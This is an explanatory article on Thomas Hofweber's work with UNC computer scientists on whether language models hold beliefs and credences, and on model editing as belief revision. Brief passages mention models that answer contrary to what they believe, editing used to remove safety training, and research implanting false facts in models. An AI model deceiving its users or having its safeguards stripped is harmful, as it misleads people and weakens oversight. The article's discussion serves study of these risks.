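# Thomas Hofweber on whether language models have beliefs, and on model editing as belief revision

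## Who Hofweber is, and the ideas his papers on language models rest on

Thomas Hofweber is a German-born professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) who works mainly on metaphysics, the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mathematics. In 2024 he and a group of computer scientists at UNC published two papers on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (roughly, the next word). They ask whether a language model can have beliefs, and whether its beliefs, if it has any, ought to fit together as a person's rationally should. They also ask what should happen to the model's other beliefs when an engineer changes one.

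Hofweber meant to study chemistry and mathematics at the University of Munich and took some philosophy classes on a whim, McIntyre (2024) reports in *Questioning AI*, a profile for UNC's research office. He left Munich with a master's degree in 1994 and finished a doctorate at Stanford in 1999, under the logician Solomon Feferman and the philosopher John Perry. He then taught at the University of Michigan until 2003, when he moved to Chapel Hill, and he has been a full professor there since 2012, according to his *Curriculum Vitæ* (Hofweber 2022). His homepage also lists a secondary appointment in data science. He has taught mathematical logic for much of his career, and around 2014 he wrote several papers on infinitely small chances, so he had worked with probability theory before using it in his work on language models.

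His two books are about metaphysics. In *Ontology and the Ambitions of Metaphysics* (2016), he argues that some questions of fact belong to metaphysics alone, but that several metaphysical projects are mistaken. In *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), he defends a form of idealism on which human minds constrain what the facts are but don't construct them, and the things that exist are wholly independent of us.

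### How he came to AI

Hofweber became interested in AI at Stanford in the 1990s, when the field "was very different from what it is now", as he told the magazine of the UNC College of Arts and Sciences in 2023. In spring 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, he began teaching a course called "AI and the Future of Humanity". His students discuss the moral status of AI systems, whether consciousness needs a biological basis and, McIntyre reports, whether AI threatens civilisation with extinction.

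Since spring 2023, Hofweber has directed the UNC AI Project, which the philosophy department runs with computer science, linguistics and the university's Parr Center for Ethics. It is largely a reading group that meets twice a month to discuss recent research. The UNC Department of Philosophy's notice for the *AI Project Reading Group* (2023) listed an article by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for one meeting that September. Rudin urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact.

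Peter Hase, then a doctoral student of the computer scientist Mohit Bansal, was one of the regulars. He told the college magazine that computer scientists "sometimes use certain terminology loosely or misuse it". He had used one such term himself in 2021, as first author of a paper on how to detect and update the "beliefs" of language models. His collaboration with Hofweber and Bansal developed around that kind of question. Outside that collaboration, Hofweber published an article with Rebecca Walker in July 2024 on privacy, interpretability and bias in medical uses of machine learning.

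In February 2024, before either paper came out, Hofweber told McIntyre that with AI "we might have a truly alien form of intelligence", and he thought studying it could help people see what is significant about being human. McIntyre also writes, without quoting him, that he is not scared by how much is still unknown about the inner workings of AI but expects the matter to become more urgent, and that understanding and controlling these systems, with safety measures in place, is crucial. UNC republished much of the profile in March 2026 as *Artificial intelligence ethics concern philosopher*.

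He also lists a project on his homepage about how humanity should prepare for its own extinction, and in August 2022 he gave a short talk called "Facing the End of Humanity". He lists the project separately from his work on AI and names no cause for the extinction, so the project and the talk are weak evidence of any position on AI risk or regulation.

### The two papers

Both papers first appeared as preprints in June 2024. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), revised in November 2025, makes the philosophical case. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) criticises the way researchers change facts in models and reports experiments of its own. The preprint listed twelve open problems with the practice, and the version published later in 2024 in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* listed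 thirteen.

Hofweber and colleagues mostly ask whether language models have beliefs and whether norms of rationality apply to those beliefs. They largely leave the question of whether actual models meet those norms to the companion paper by Hase and colleagues. Hase and colleagues also address conceptual questions, in a long critique of what an edit ought to achieve that precedes their experiments.

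Computer scientists often call a system rational if it does what it should. Hofweber and colleagues call this the *deflationary* notion of rationality. It gives the title question of the philosophical paper an uninteresting answer, because any AI that works properly counts as rational, whatever goes on inside it. They are concerned instead with the *representational* notion, which is about internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and whether those states stand in the right relations to one another and to the behaviour they cause. Two pupils may both write 12 at the bottom of a sum, one by sound arithmetic and the other through two mistakes that cancel out. Their answers are equally good, but only the first pupil reasoned properly.

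Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model's inner workings matter even if its answers are good. People explain and predict one another in terms of beliefs and desires, and the same method should work on a model if its intelligence rests on similar states. If its intelligence rests on something else, such as shuffling meaningless symbols, anyone who wants to predict the model or make it safe will need different tools.

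Something that is not rational can be either arational or irrational. A toaster is *arational* because no norm of rationality applies to it. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France is *irrational*, because such a norm applies to her and she violates it. A chatbot that contradicts itself could be either, and the contradiction alone does not show which.

### Training, belief and credence

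Hofweber and colleagues think the answer depends on how a model was trained. In pre-training, the first stage, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the probabilities it assigns to the next token match how a vast body of text continues. After "Humpty Dumpty sat on a", a pre-trained model should put nearly all its probability on "wall", and whether the sentence is true doesn't affect how well the model has done.

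Fine-tuning is any further training of a pre-trained model, for instance on questions paired with good answers. In one widely used kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second model learns from the ratings to score answers, and developers use those scores as the reward when they adjust the first model's weights. If a user asks whether a metal bowl can go in the microwave, a rater can mark down a fluent but false answer, so the reward can depend on more than likeness to the training text. Much of the philosophical argument depends on this, since Hofweber and colleagues hold that models with only pre-training are generally arational, while fine-tuning for truthfulness can give a model beliefs and make it subject to norms of rationality.

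To believe something, in the plain sense, is to take it to be true, and belief in this sense is all or nothing. Credence measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher the credence, the harder the belief is to dislodge with new evidence. A credence differs from a belief about chances, though the two are easy to confuse. If you toss a coin and cover it with your hand, you no longer believe that it has an even chance of showing heads, because it has already landed one way or the other. But your credence that it shows heads is still 0.5.

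The norms in both papers are mainly coherence norms, which concern how beliefs or credences fit together. The simplest norm for full belief is the one about Paris, that a person ought not to believe both a proposition and its negation. The leading proposal for credences is *probabilism*, the view that they ought to obey the axioms of probability. For example, someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain ought to have credence 0.3 that it will not. These norms are *synchronic*, meaning that they govern what a person believes at one time. *Diachronic* norms, which include those for belief revision, govern how beliefs change over time.

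### Revising a belief and editing a model

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information comes in. The classical theory dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It deals only with full belief. Each belief is a sentence in a formal language, and the agent is idealised so that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. When new information is consistent with what she already believes, she simply adds it.

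Belief revision is hardest when new information conflicts with what you already believe. Suppose you believe that your neighbour is at home, and that her car is in the drive whenever she is at home. You look out and the drive is empty. You cannot keep both beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which one to give up. Hase and colleagues cite the standard advice to give up whatever has the least explanatory power and informational value. They add that philosophers have tried many times to turn this into a definite rule but have not agreed on one.

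Bayesian theory handles the same case by degrees. You begin with a credence in some hypothesis *h*, here that your neighbour is at home, and then you learn a piece of evidence *e*, the empty drive. Your new credence in *h* should equal your old credence in *h* on the supposition that *e*, which Bayes' theorem lets you calculate:

cr(*h* | *e*) = cr(*e* | *h*) × cr(*h*) / cr(*e*)

Say you were 0.8 confident that she was at home. You also thought the drive would be empty one time in ten when she was in, because her son borrows the car, and seven times in ten when she was out. Your credence in an empty drive was therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.22. To find how confident you should now be that she is at home, you divide the 0.08 from the first product by 0.22, which gives about 0.36. This is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability a claim should have once you have taken the evidence into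 account. You now think it more likely than not that the neighbour has gone out, but you have not given up either of your beliefs about her.

Hase and colleagues treat the Bayesian theory as the gold standard for belief revision, and the usual argument for it is about betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not. She will consider it fair to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects one dollar whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a variant with some bets placed before the evidence arrives and some after it extends the argument to updating. The result describes an ideal that real reasoners cannot meet, because exact Bayesian calculation quickly becomes too much for them. Hase and colleagues set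 this objection aside to concentrate on conceptual difficulties.

Model editing is a much newer subject. Some of a language model's information is wrong from the start or goes out of date, and retraining the model or training it further is an inefficient way to fix a single fact. Researchers have looked for ways to change one fact at a time, and Hase and colleagues count at least 17 papers on the problem from 2023 alone. Facts are usually written as triples of subject, relation and object. Hase and colleagues give the example of Beyoncé, *latest album*, *Cowboy Carter*, which was current in 2024.

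A model edit changes the model's output for a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", usually by adjusting the weights. Researchers also want the model's other answers to change wherever the new fact bears on them and to stay the same everywhere else. If the edit adds a new Beyoncé album, for example, the model should give a higher number when asked how many albums she has made, and it should still give Houston as her birthplace.

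Earlier researchers described the goal of model editing as updating a model with new knowledge while keeping its knowledge logically consistent, which is close to what AGM theorists ask of a rational agent. Hase and colleagues take this similarity seriously and conclude that model editing inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision. Model editing also presupposes that a model has beliefs to revise, and they consider that still in doubt.

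## The philosophical argument: which language models have beliefs, and how strongly they hold them

Hofweber and colleagues start by distinguishing carrying information from having beliefs. Tracks in the snow carry the information that an animal has passed, and a dictionary contains information about words, but neither believes anything. A language model could likewise contain most of the information in an encyclopaedia without having any beliefs.

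A belief also has a *standard of correctness*, which is truth. A belief is supposed to meet this standard and is defective if it fails. If you believe that it is snowing and it isn't, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that it is snowing. Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, a phrase that goes back to Bernard Williams.

Pre-training only improves a model's predictions of text, so an internal state meets its standard if it helps with prediction, even if the state is false. For example, many people have written the false claim that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. A state that leads the model to predict this claim fully meets the standard. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the internal states of pre-trained models are not, in general, beliefs.

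They think this holds even if the model has built up a *world model*, an internal representation of the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe a small model called Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to identify from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%. When they altered the activity to match a different position, the model predicted different moves, so it seems to represent the board and to use the representation. But if the players in the training games had often misremembered the position and moved accordingly, training would have favoured a representation of the board as they remembered it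 rather than as it was.

Hofweber and colleagues assume without argument that language models have internal states that represent the world. Hofweber lists what models represent among the questions he is still working on. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do have such states because they meet five conditions from philosophical theories of representation, for instance that the states carry information and that they cause behaviour. They also mention less favourable evidence, such as work suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of separate rules instead of a few principles.

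### Whether training for prediction rules out belief

The step most open to doubt is the inference from what training rewards to what the internal states are for. Getting things right often helps achieve some other goal, so systems with other goals can be expected to track the truth in many contexts, as Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann point out in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. For example, a model that has accurate information about where Paris is will predict the text of a travel guide better than one that doesn't.

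Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, and it favoured true beliefs only so far as they helped with that. If truth became the standard for human belief because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, it could have become the standard for a pre-trained model's states because it helped the model predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point against the argument that models represent nothing because developers train them only to predict words. They say this argument would threaten human cognition too.

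Hofweber and colleagues could reply that predicting text well systematically conflicts with being accurate, since a model predicts better if it reproduces common errors. But survival can also conflict with accuracy, since an animal that takes every rustle for a predator may live longer than one that judges rustles accurately. The difference seems to be one of degree, and to show that it separates having beliefs from having none, they would need a theory of how states get their functions. They admit that it is unclear what exactly it takes for a state to have truth as its standard, and they leave the question for other work.

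Hofweber and colleagues do avoid a cruder mistake, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that because a model was pre-trained to predict tokens, it does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. Hofweber and colleagues make a claim about what a model's states are supposed to do, which leaves open how capable the model is, and they allow that later training can change what those states are supposed to do.

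### Three ways for truth to become the standard

Fine-tuning is the way that matters most for today's chatbots. If developers train a model to give truthful answers, it can acquire the function of producing truthful text. The internal states that cause its answers can then also have truth as their standard, which would make them beliefs.

A camera could do the same, because the model's states would respond to what the camera shows much as a person's beliefs respond to what she sees. But images alone are not enough. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text and comic books, which takes in pictures but cannot perceive anything, because the pictures don't connect it to the world in the right way.

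Developers could also choose the pre-training text for its truth. If they do, and this is part of the point of building the model, then its states are arguably supposed to be true as well as to fit the text. If the text is true only by luck, the states are still only supposed to fit it. Oddly, if two developers trained identical models on the same text, and only one had selected it for truth, only that developer's model would have beliefs, even though both models would give the same answers to every question. Hofweber and colleagues care about belief partly because it helps people predict what a model will do, and in this case it would not help.

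They raise an objection to the fine-tuning route themselves. In RLHF, the reward depends on what human raters believe. If a rater wrongly thinks a metal bowl is safe in a microwave, she will reward the model for saying so. The model's connection to truth may then be too loose for it to have beliefs. They see a similar problem with cameras, which show how things appear, and note that philosophers have long asked whether human perception has the same problem. They don't resolve the matter, but in their conclusion they still count RLHF as fine-tuning for truthfulness.

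Other philosophers disagree on the same point. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a model's internal states could be about the world. According to Millière and Buckner's summary of the paper, fine-tuning on human preferences can select internal states because they help produce factually accurate text, which gives those states the function of representing the world. On this view, a model can represent the world without a camera, and adding a camera would not be enough to make it do so. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses a similar method to reach a less favourable conclusion, that features inside a pre-trained model represent which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world.

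Much depends on what determines a state's function. If the function is whatever training selected the state for, then RLHF gives states the function of winning raters' approval, which depends on politeness and helpfulness as well as apparent truth. If developers' intentions can determine the function, as Millière and Buckner allow for some artificial systems, then telling raters to reward true answers may be enough to give a state the function of tracking truth, even if raters sometimes make mistakes. Hofweber and colleagues appeal to the developers' purpose when they discuss selected text, and doing the same for RLHF would be their best defence of it. The objection also applies only to human ratings. If a program checks a model's sums, the reward depends on whether the sums are right, regardless of what anyone believes.

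### Why beliefs that aim at truth should be coherent

A proposition and its negation can't both be true, so a model that believes both must have at least one false belief. If truth is the standard for its beliefs, the norm against contradiction applies to it. This argument doesn't apply to a model that has only been pre-trained. On the internet, some people say a certain diet works and others say it doesn't, and a model that has learned both claims has learned its training data well. Hofweber and colleagues think it would be unjustified to demand coherence of such a model, because that would conflict with what it is supposed to learn.

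They contrast this with people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But much of what people learn comes from other people, who contradict one another just as web pages do. Hofweber and colleagues answer that conflicting evidence still points to a coherent world. One could say the same of conflicting web pages, so the difference must lie in the aim rather than the data, since people are trying to get the world right and a pre-trained model only has to predict text. Inconsistent text also doesn't force a model to be inconsistent, because the model might learn which kinds of writer say which things, a possibility that Hase and colleagues explore.

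### From next-token probabilities to credences

Norms on credences raise a further difficulty, because it isn't obvious that a language model has credences. Credences are in whole propositions, whereas the model assigns probabilities to tokens. Hofweber and colleagues connect token probabilities to credences with the *Minimal Assent Connection* (MAC). They ask the model whether *p* is the case and look at the probability it assigns to assent.

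Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ways a model might assent to a proposition *p* to get its assent probability, as(*p*). Suppose *p* is the proposition that the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and the model is asked "Is it the case that the Nile is longer than the Amazon?" If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, and other ways of assenting, such as "yeah", "indeed" and "I couldn't agree more", a total of 0.14, then as(*p*) is 0.54. Treating the probability of "yes" alone as the model's credence would be simpler, but it would leave out those other answers.

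This is still too low, because the model may avoid the question, for instance by replying that as an AI it can't discuss such things. Suppose that answers of this sort take up 0.40 of the probability and that the remaining 0.06 goes to "no" and other ways of dissenting. This last figure is the dissent probability, ds(*p*). Hofweber and colleagues leave the evasions out and define the credence as assent's share of what remains:

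cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

The model's credence that the Nile is longer is therefore 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9. Researchers can use a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.40 and "no" has a probability of 0.05, the shortcut gives 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. Researchers would need to test how closely the shortcut matches the full calculation for real models.

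Hofweber and colleagues leave out answers such as "I am sure that *p*", although anyone who says this assents to *p*. They think such an answer makes two claims, that *p* is the case and that the speaker is sure of it, and only the first is assent. A rational speaker says she is certain only if her credence is high, and Hofweber and colleagues want to check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences in the same way. The check would be partly circular if those expressions helped to determine the credences.

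MAC applies to any proposition and requires no change to the model. However, it divides out evasive answers, so a model that assents with probability 0.009, dissents with probability 0.001, and evades the question the other 99% of the time also gets a credence of 0.9. It is debatable whether a preference that appears in one answer out of a hundred measures how strongly the model believes something.

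In *On the attribution of confidence* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street distinguish three ways of measuring a model's credences. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street find all three unreliable. The first is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer depends partly on chance, because chatbots pick their words at random from the likely ones. The second is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on settings that the user controls. The third, which includes MAC, starts from the output probabilities and so avoids the randomness of sampled answers. Keeling and Street object that no one has shown how to get from the probability of a string of symbols to a credence in a proposition.

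MAC is a proposal for doing so, and Hofweber and colleagues defend it mainly on the grounds that it is natural, since a more confident model should give "yes" a higher probability. They also say that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a model with a credence of 0.95 is harder to dissuade than one with a credence of 0.7. Researchers could test this by giving models counter-evidence of varying strength. If models with higher credences took stronger evidence to dissuade, that would support MAC better than its naturalness does.

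### The accuracy argument for probabilism

If the same model is asked whether the Nile is *not* longer than the Amazon, and it gives assent a probability of 0.12 and dissent 0.48, its credence in not-*p* is 0.12 / 0.60, or 0.2. Its credences in *p* and not-*p* then add up to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, but probabilism requires them to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately let MAC allow this. They don't want a definition of credence that makes every model coherent, because a model's failure to treat dissent from *p* as assent to not-*p* should count against its rationality.

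To show that the model ought to do better, they use an argument that James Joyce published in 1998. If truth is the goal, credences should be close to 1 for true propositions and close to 0 for false ones. The *Brier score* measures how far off they are. It adds up the squared differences between each proposition's credence and its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

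If the Nile is longer, the model's score is 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05. If it isn't, the score is 0.9² + 0.8², or 1.45. Subtracting half of the excess 0.1 from each credence leaves 0.85 and 0.15.

| Credences in *p* and not-*p* | Score if *p* is true | Score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |

The new credences are more accurate in both cases, so you can tell they are better without knowing anything about rivers. Joyce proved the general result that for any credences that break the axioms of probability, there are others that obey the axioms and are more accurate however things turn out. If credences already obey the axioms, no others are more accurate in every case.

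The argument doesn't show that coherent credences are accurate. Credences of 0.1 and 0.9 are coherent, but if the Nile is longer they score 1.62, far worse than the incoherent pair. The argument also requires the assumption that accuracy is what matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls credal veritism. The supplement says that even opponents of this assumption can accept that probabilism follows from it. Hofweber and colleagues need only that conditional, since they have already argued that fine-tuned models aim at truth. A model with only pre-training doesn't have that aim. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that larger pre-trained models have more coherent credences, but a model can have coherent credences without being subject to a norm that requires them.

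The choice of measure matters too. If you add up the plain differences instead of their squares, both pairs score 0.3 if *p* is true and 1.7 if it is false, and no coherent pair does better than the original in both cases. The argument therefore needs a reason for preferring squares, or something like them, that doesn't already assume probabilism. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2022) raises the further problem that comparisons of accuracy may depend on the language used to express the estimates. These objections apply to probabilism for people as well, so they give no special reason to exempt language models. Hofweber and colleagues claim only that the norm applies to models as much as it does to people.

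### What a yes-or-no question can measure

A model may favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the proposition. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models in English, German and Polish and found that they lean towards "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, whereas people tend to agree. Models also sometimes answer equivalent questions inconsistently, so Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes-or-no questions, for example by using synonyms or adding a phrase that invites agreement.

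A bias of this kind could fully explain the Nile example. Suppose the model is perfectly coherent, with odds of 6 to 1 that the Nile is longer, or a credence of about 0.86. Suppose also that it has a habit of saying "yes" that multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5, whatever the question. Its odds of assenting to *p* become 9 to 1, and its odds of assenting to not-*p*, which were 1 to 6, become 1 to 4. MAC converts these into credences of 0.9 and 0.2, so a verbal habit looks like a failure of rationality. Such behaviour may be better explained in non-rational terms. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) discusses the choice between rational and non-rational explanations, using methods that social scientists developed for understanding other cultures.

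The obvious remedy is to vary the question. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) recommends this for moral questions, and uses a simple formula in which the framing shifts the answer by a fixed amount in either direction. You could use this formula to recover the odds of 6 to 1 from the two Nile answers. But the calculation assumes that the credences are coherent, so it can't test whether they are. To test that, a researcher would first have to measure the model's bias on other questions and then correct for it.

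Lying is a more serious difficulty for MAC, which measures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, the belief a model shows in its answers. They say MAC won't work for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. Making sense of such a lie requires a way to identify the model's beliefs apart from the text it produces, and they are unsure whether there is one. MAC is therefore of little use when a model may be deceiving its users, which is when someone most wants to know what it believes.

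Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) instead tested two methods that look for beliefs inside the model, using probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes failed to generalise in basic ways. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of their training statements. The probes had probably learned to detect some feature that usually goes with truth, such as being the kind of simple positive sentence found on Wikipedia.

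### Rival accounts of belief in models

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent and uniform, meaning that the same method finds it in every subject area, and the model should use it to produce its output. MAC does well on uniformity because it uses the same question for every proposition. It can't establish that the model uses the representation, because it measures only the output and not what caused it.

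The two accounts differ most over coherence. For Herrmann and Levinstein, coherence is part of what makes a representation belief-like, so if a model is badly incoherent, you have a reason to doubt that you have found its beliefs. For Hofweber and colleagues, a fine-tuned model can have badly incoherent beliefs, which make it irrational. They need this possibility because believers must be able to violate a norm of coherence for it to be a norm. But people stop treating answers as evidence of belief once the answers become chaotic enough, and Hofweber and colleagues don't say how chaotic a model's answers would have to be.

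Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, since nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires partly by what they lead someone to do. They find the way models play games suggestive but not decisive, and leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. So a model could have internal states that aim at truth and still lack beliefs by their standard. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more willing to attribute beliefs to models. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, people reliably recognise when someone, including a chatbot, is answering a question, and answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. This argument starts from what a system does, so how the system was trained matters much less than it does for Hofweber and colleagues.

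Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, urged caution about the word "believes" in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that nothing has beliefs about the world in the full sense unless it can update them in response to evidence from the world. Hofweber and colleagues accept something close to his premise about the models. They doubt that present language models have evidence in the relevant sense, and conclude that norms for updating don't yet apply to them. They still allow that these models have beliefs, because they think a state can have truth as its standard even if the model can't rationally correct it.

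## The conceptual critique: why it is unclear what an edited model should believe

To judge whether an edit has worked, you need to know how the model should answer questions other than the one the edit targeted. According to Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, the researchers who introduced model editing in 2020 wanted an edit to change its target, leave everything else unchanged and need little computation. Later researchers also wanted the model to give the new answer when the question was reworded, and then to change its answers about anything the new fact entails. This last requirement brought editing close to belief revision.

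Hase and colleagues use their Beyoncé example to show how quickly this becomes difficult. Suppose an engineer changes a model's answer about her latest album from *Renaissance* to *Cowboy Carter*. The number of songs she has written should presumably go up along with the number of albums, but the new fact doesn't determine by how much. It is also unclear whether the model should say she has made a country album, since the title is only a hint.

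Hase and colleagues list open problems about what a correct edit would be, how to test for one, and whether models have beliefs to edit.

### What a correct edit would be

What you should conclude from evidence depends on what you already believe. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven." A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so it seems to support the first claim as well as the second. This is odd, because you can look at an apple without learning anything about ravens.

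On the Bayesian view, the apple does support the claim, by an amount that depends on how many objects you think you haven't seen. Say you have seen only black ravens, are 0.9 confident that all ravens are black, and give the remaining 0.1 to the possibility that exactly one unseen object is a raven of another colour. If there is only one unseen object and it turns out to be a green apple, your confidence should rise to 1. If there are a thousand and you examine one at random, you would miss a non-black raven, if there were one, 999 times in a thousand, so finding an apple should raise your confidence only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999), or about 0.90009.

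Two people who see the same apple can therefore rationally reach different conclusions, and so could two models after the same edit. If an edited model gives a surprising answer, the edit may have failed, or the answer may follow from something else the model believes. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on editing that took this into account. They suggest using prompts or probes to find out a model's background beliefs. But answers to prompts vary with the wording and probes have failed to generalise, so researchers would be using doubtful evidence of a model's background beliefs to interpret its answers after an edit, which are also doubtful evidence of what it believes.

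Some edits leave several possibilities open. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and Hase and colleagues say it is unclear what probability the model should then assign to Obama being American. Even a simpler edit, such as one saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, leaves many other places where the prime minister might live.

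A Bayesian agent would have an answer, because its earlier credences determine how likely each possibility is if the two men are compatriots. But a test writer has to choose which earlier credences to assume, so this is largely the problem of background beliefs again.

Hase and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Lewis's 1979 proposal to consider the possible world most similar to our own, but point out that it is often unclear which world that is. Lewis was also explaining counterfactuals, claims about what would have been the case, whereas an edit may represent something the model learns about the actual world. The difference matters for an example they take from existing tests, in which the model has to say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in London. Someone who learned this would conclude that workers had moved the tower or that she had been wrong about its location,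 whereas someone who only imagined the builders choosing London would conclude that, in that scenario, Seattle never had the tower.

The edit contains only the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", so it doesn't show which of these the engineer means. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context. People interpret a claim using the conversation around it, its source and any evidence given with it, but most editing methods receive none of these.

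The source of an edit matters because it isn't obvious that a model should accept every edit. Hase and colleagues call a model *corrigible* if it would accept any edit, and they want to test editing methods on a model's most basic beliefs, since these are the hardest to change. But nobody knows what else would be true if such a belief were false. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, perhaps the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Engineers may also want a model to resist some changes, such as when a user tries to convince it of a falsehood or someone with access to the weights tries to remove its safety training. *Position*, a paper on the risks of editing, warns that editing tools may attract malicious users because they are cheap, effective and hard to detect, and it calls for research on tamper-resistant models. No model can both accept every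 edit and resist malicious ones, so researchers need to say which behavior they want before they test for it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found a practical way to supply some of the missing context. They start from a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false fact is true. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same. The engineer can choose between these possible worlds by specifying one in the description. This doesn't help if the consequences are too far-reaching for the engineer to work out, and it leaves open what a rational agent would conclude from the false fact alone.

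Even if the consequences are clear, working them all out takes computation. People usually think about a surprising observation for a while and then stop, which Hase and colleagues consider rational. They want researchers to control for computation when comparing editing methods, and they know of no work that does so. Pinter and Elhadad think the computation required could be very large. They point to older research that found that keeping a set of logical statements consistent is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

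### How to test an edit

Suppose biologists discover a new species and an engineer edits a model to believe that the species is a vertebrate. This should change the model's estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but Hase and colleagues point out that it is hard to say by how much. Most people don't know enough zoology, experts could reasonably disagree, and people are bad at putting numbers on uncertain questions. Someone also has to combine the experts' estimates into one correct answer. If half of them say 0.05 and half say 0.45, the average is 0.25, which none of them believes.

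Other test questions are too vague to have a correct answer. One dataset counts it as true that half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck, although people argue about what that means. Another gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, while a Google search lists 13 professions for him. Hase and colleagues think a model should reasonably dispute claims like these instead of accepting them as simply true or false.

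Almost all tests also replace true answers with false ones, although one of the main uses of editing is to correct mistakes. In earlier work, Hase found that falsehoods are easier to insert than mistakes are to correct. To test corrections, researchers need questions that a model gets wrong, and as models improve, more of these are questions that only specialists can answer. Researchers could use events from after a model's training data ends, but learning recent news may be different from giving up an old misunderstanding.

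Later researchers found more ordinary faults in the tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues, in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits under more realistic conditions and found that they worked 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. They blame earlier testing practices, especially teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer so far and checks only whether the model predicts the next token. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the choice of metric can change which editing method ranks best. Yao, Chen and colleagues, in *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, a progress report by researchers in the field, concede that an edited model may name a company's new chief executive when asked directly but revert to the old one in a story.

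Better tests could fix these faults, but they wouldn't show how likely the new vertebrate is to be venomous. *BeliefShift* (2026) summarises the critique by Hase and colleagues as a claim that current editing methods lack consistency and locality. This leaves out their more basic complaint that researchers often can't say what a perfect method should achieve.

### Whether a model has beliefs to edit

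A pre-trained model learns from text by many authors who disagree, so some researchers think of it as a simulator of agents rather than an agent. On this view, which Hase and colleagues take partly from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, the model has no beliefs of its own and represents the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating. In a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase gave the example of a model that answers one wording of a question as an educated liberal would and another as a conservative expert would. The answers may conflict even though the model has represented both people correctly.

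If a model is a simulator, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit should change, and the new fact may appear in some contexts but not in others. Slocum and colleagues saw something like this in a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but picked it out when asked to find what was false in a text that stated it. Models trained on less absurd falsehoods mostly did not pick them out, which is harder to explain if a model simply switches between simulated authors.

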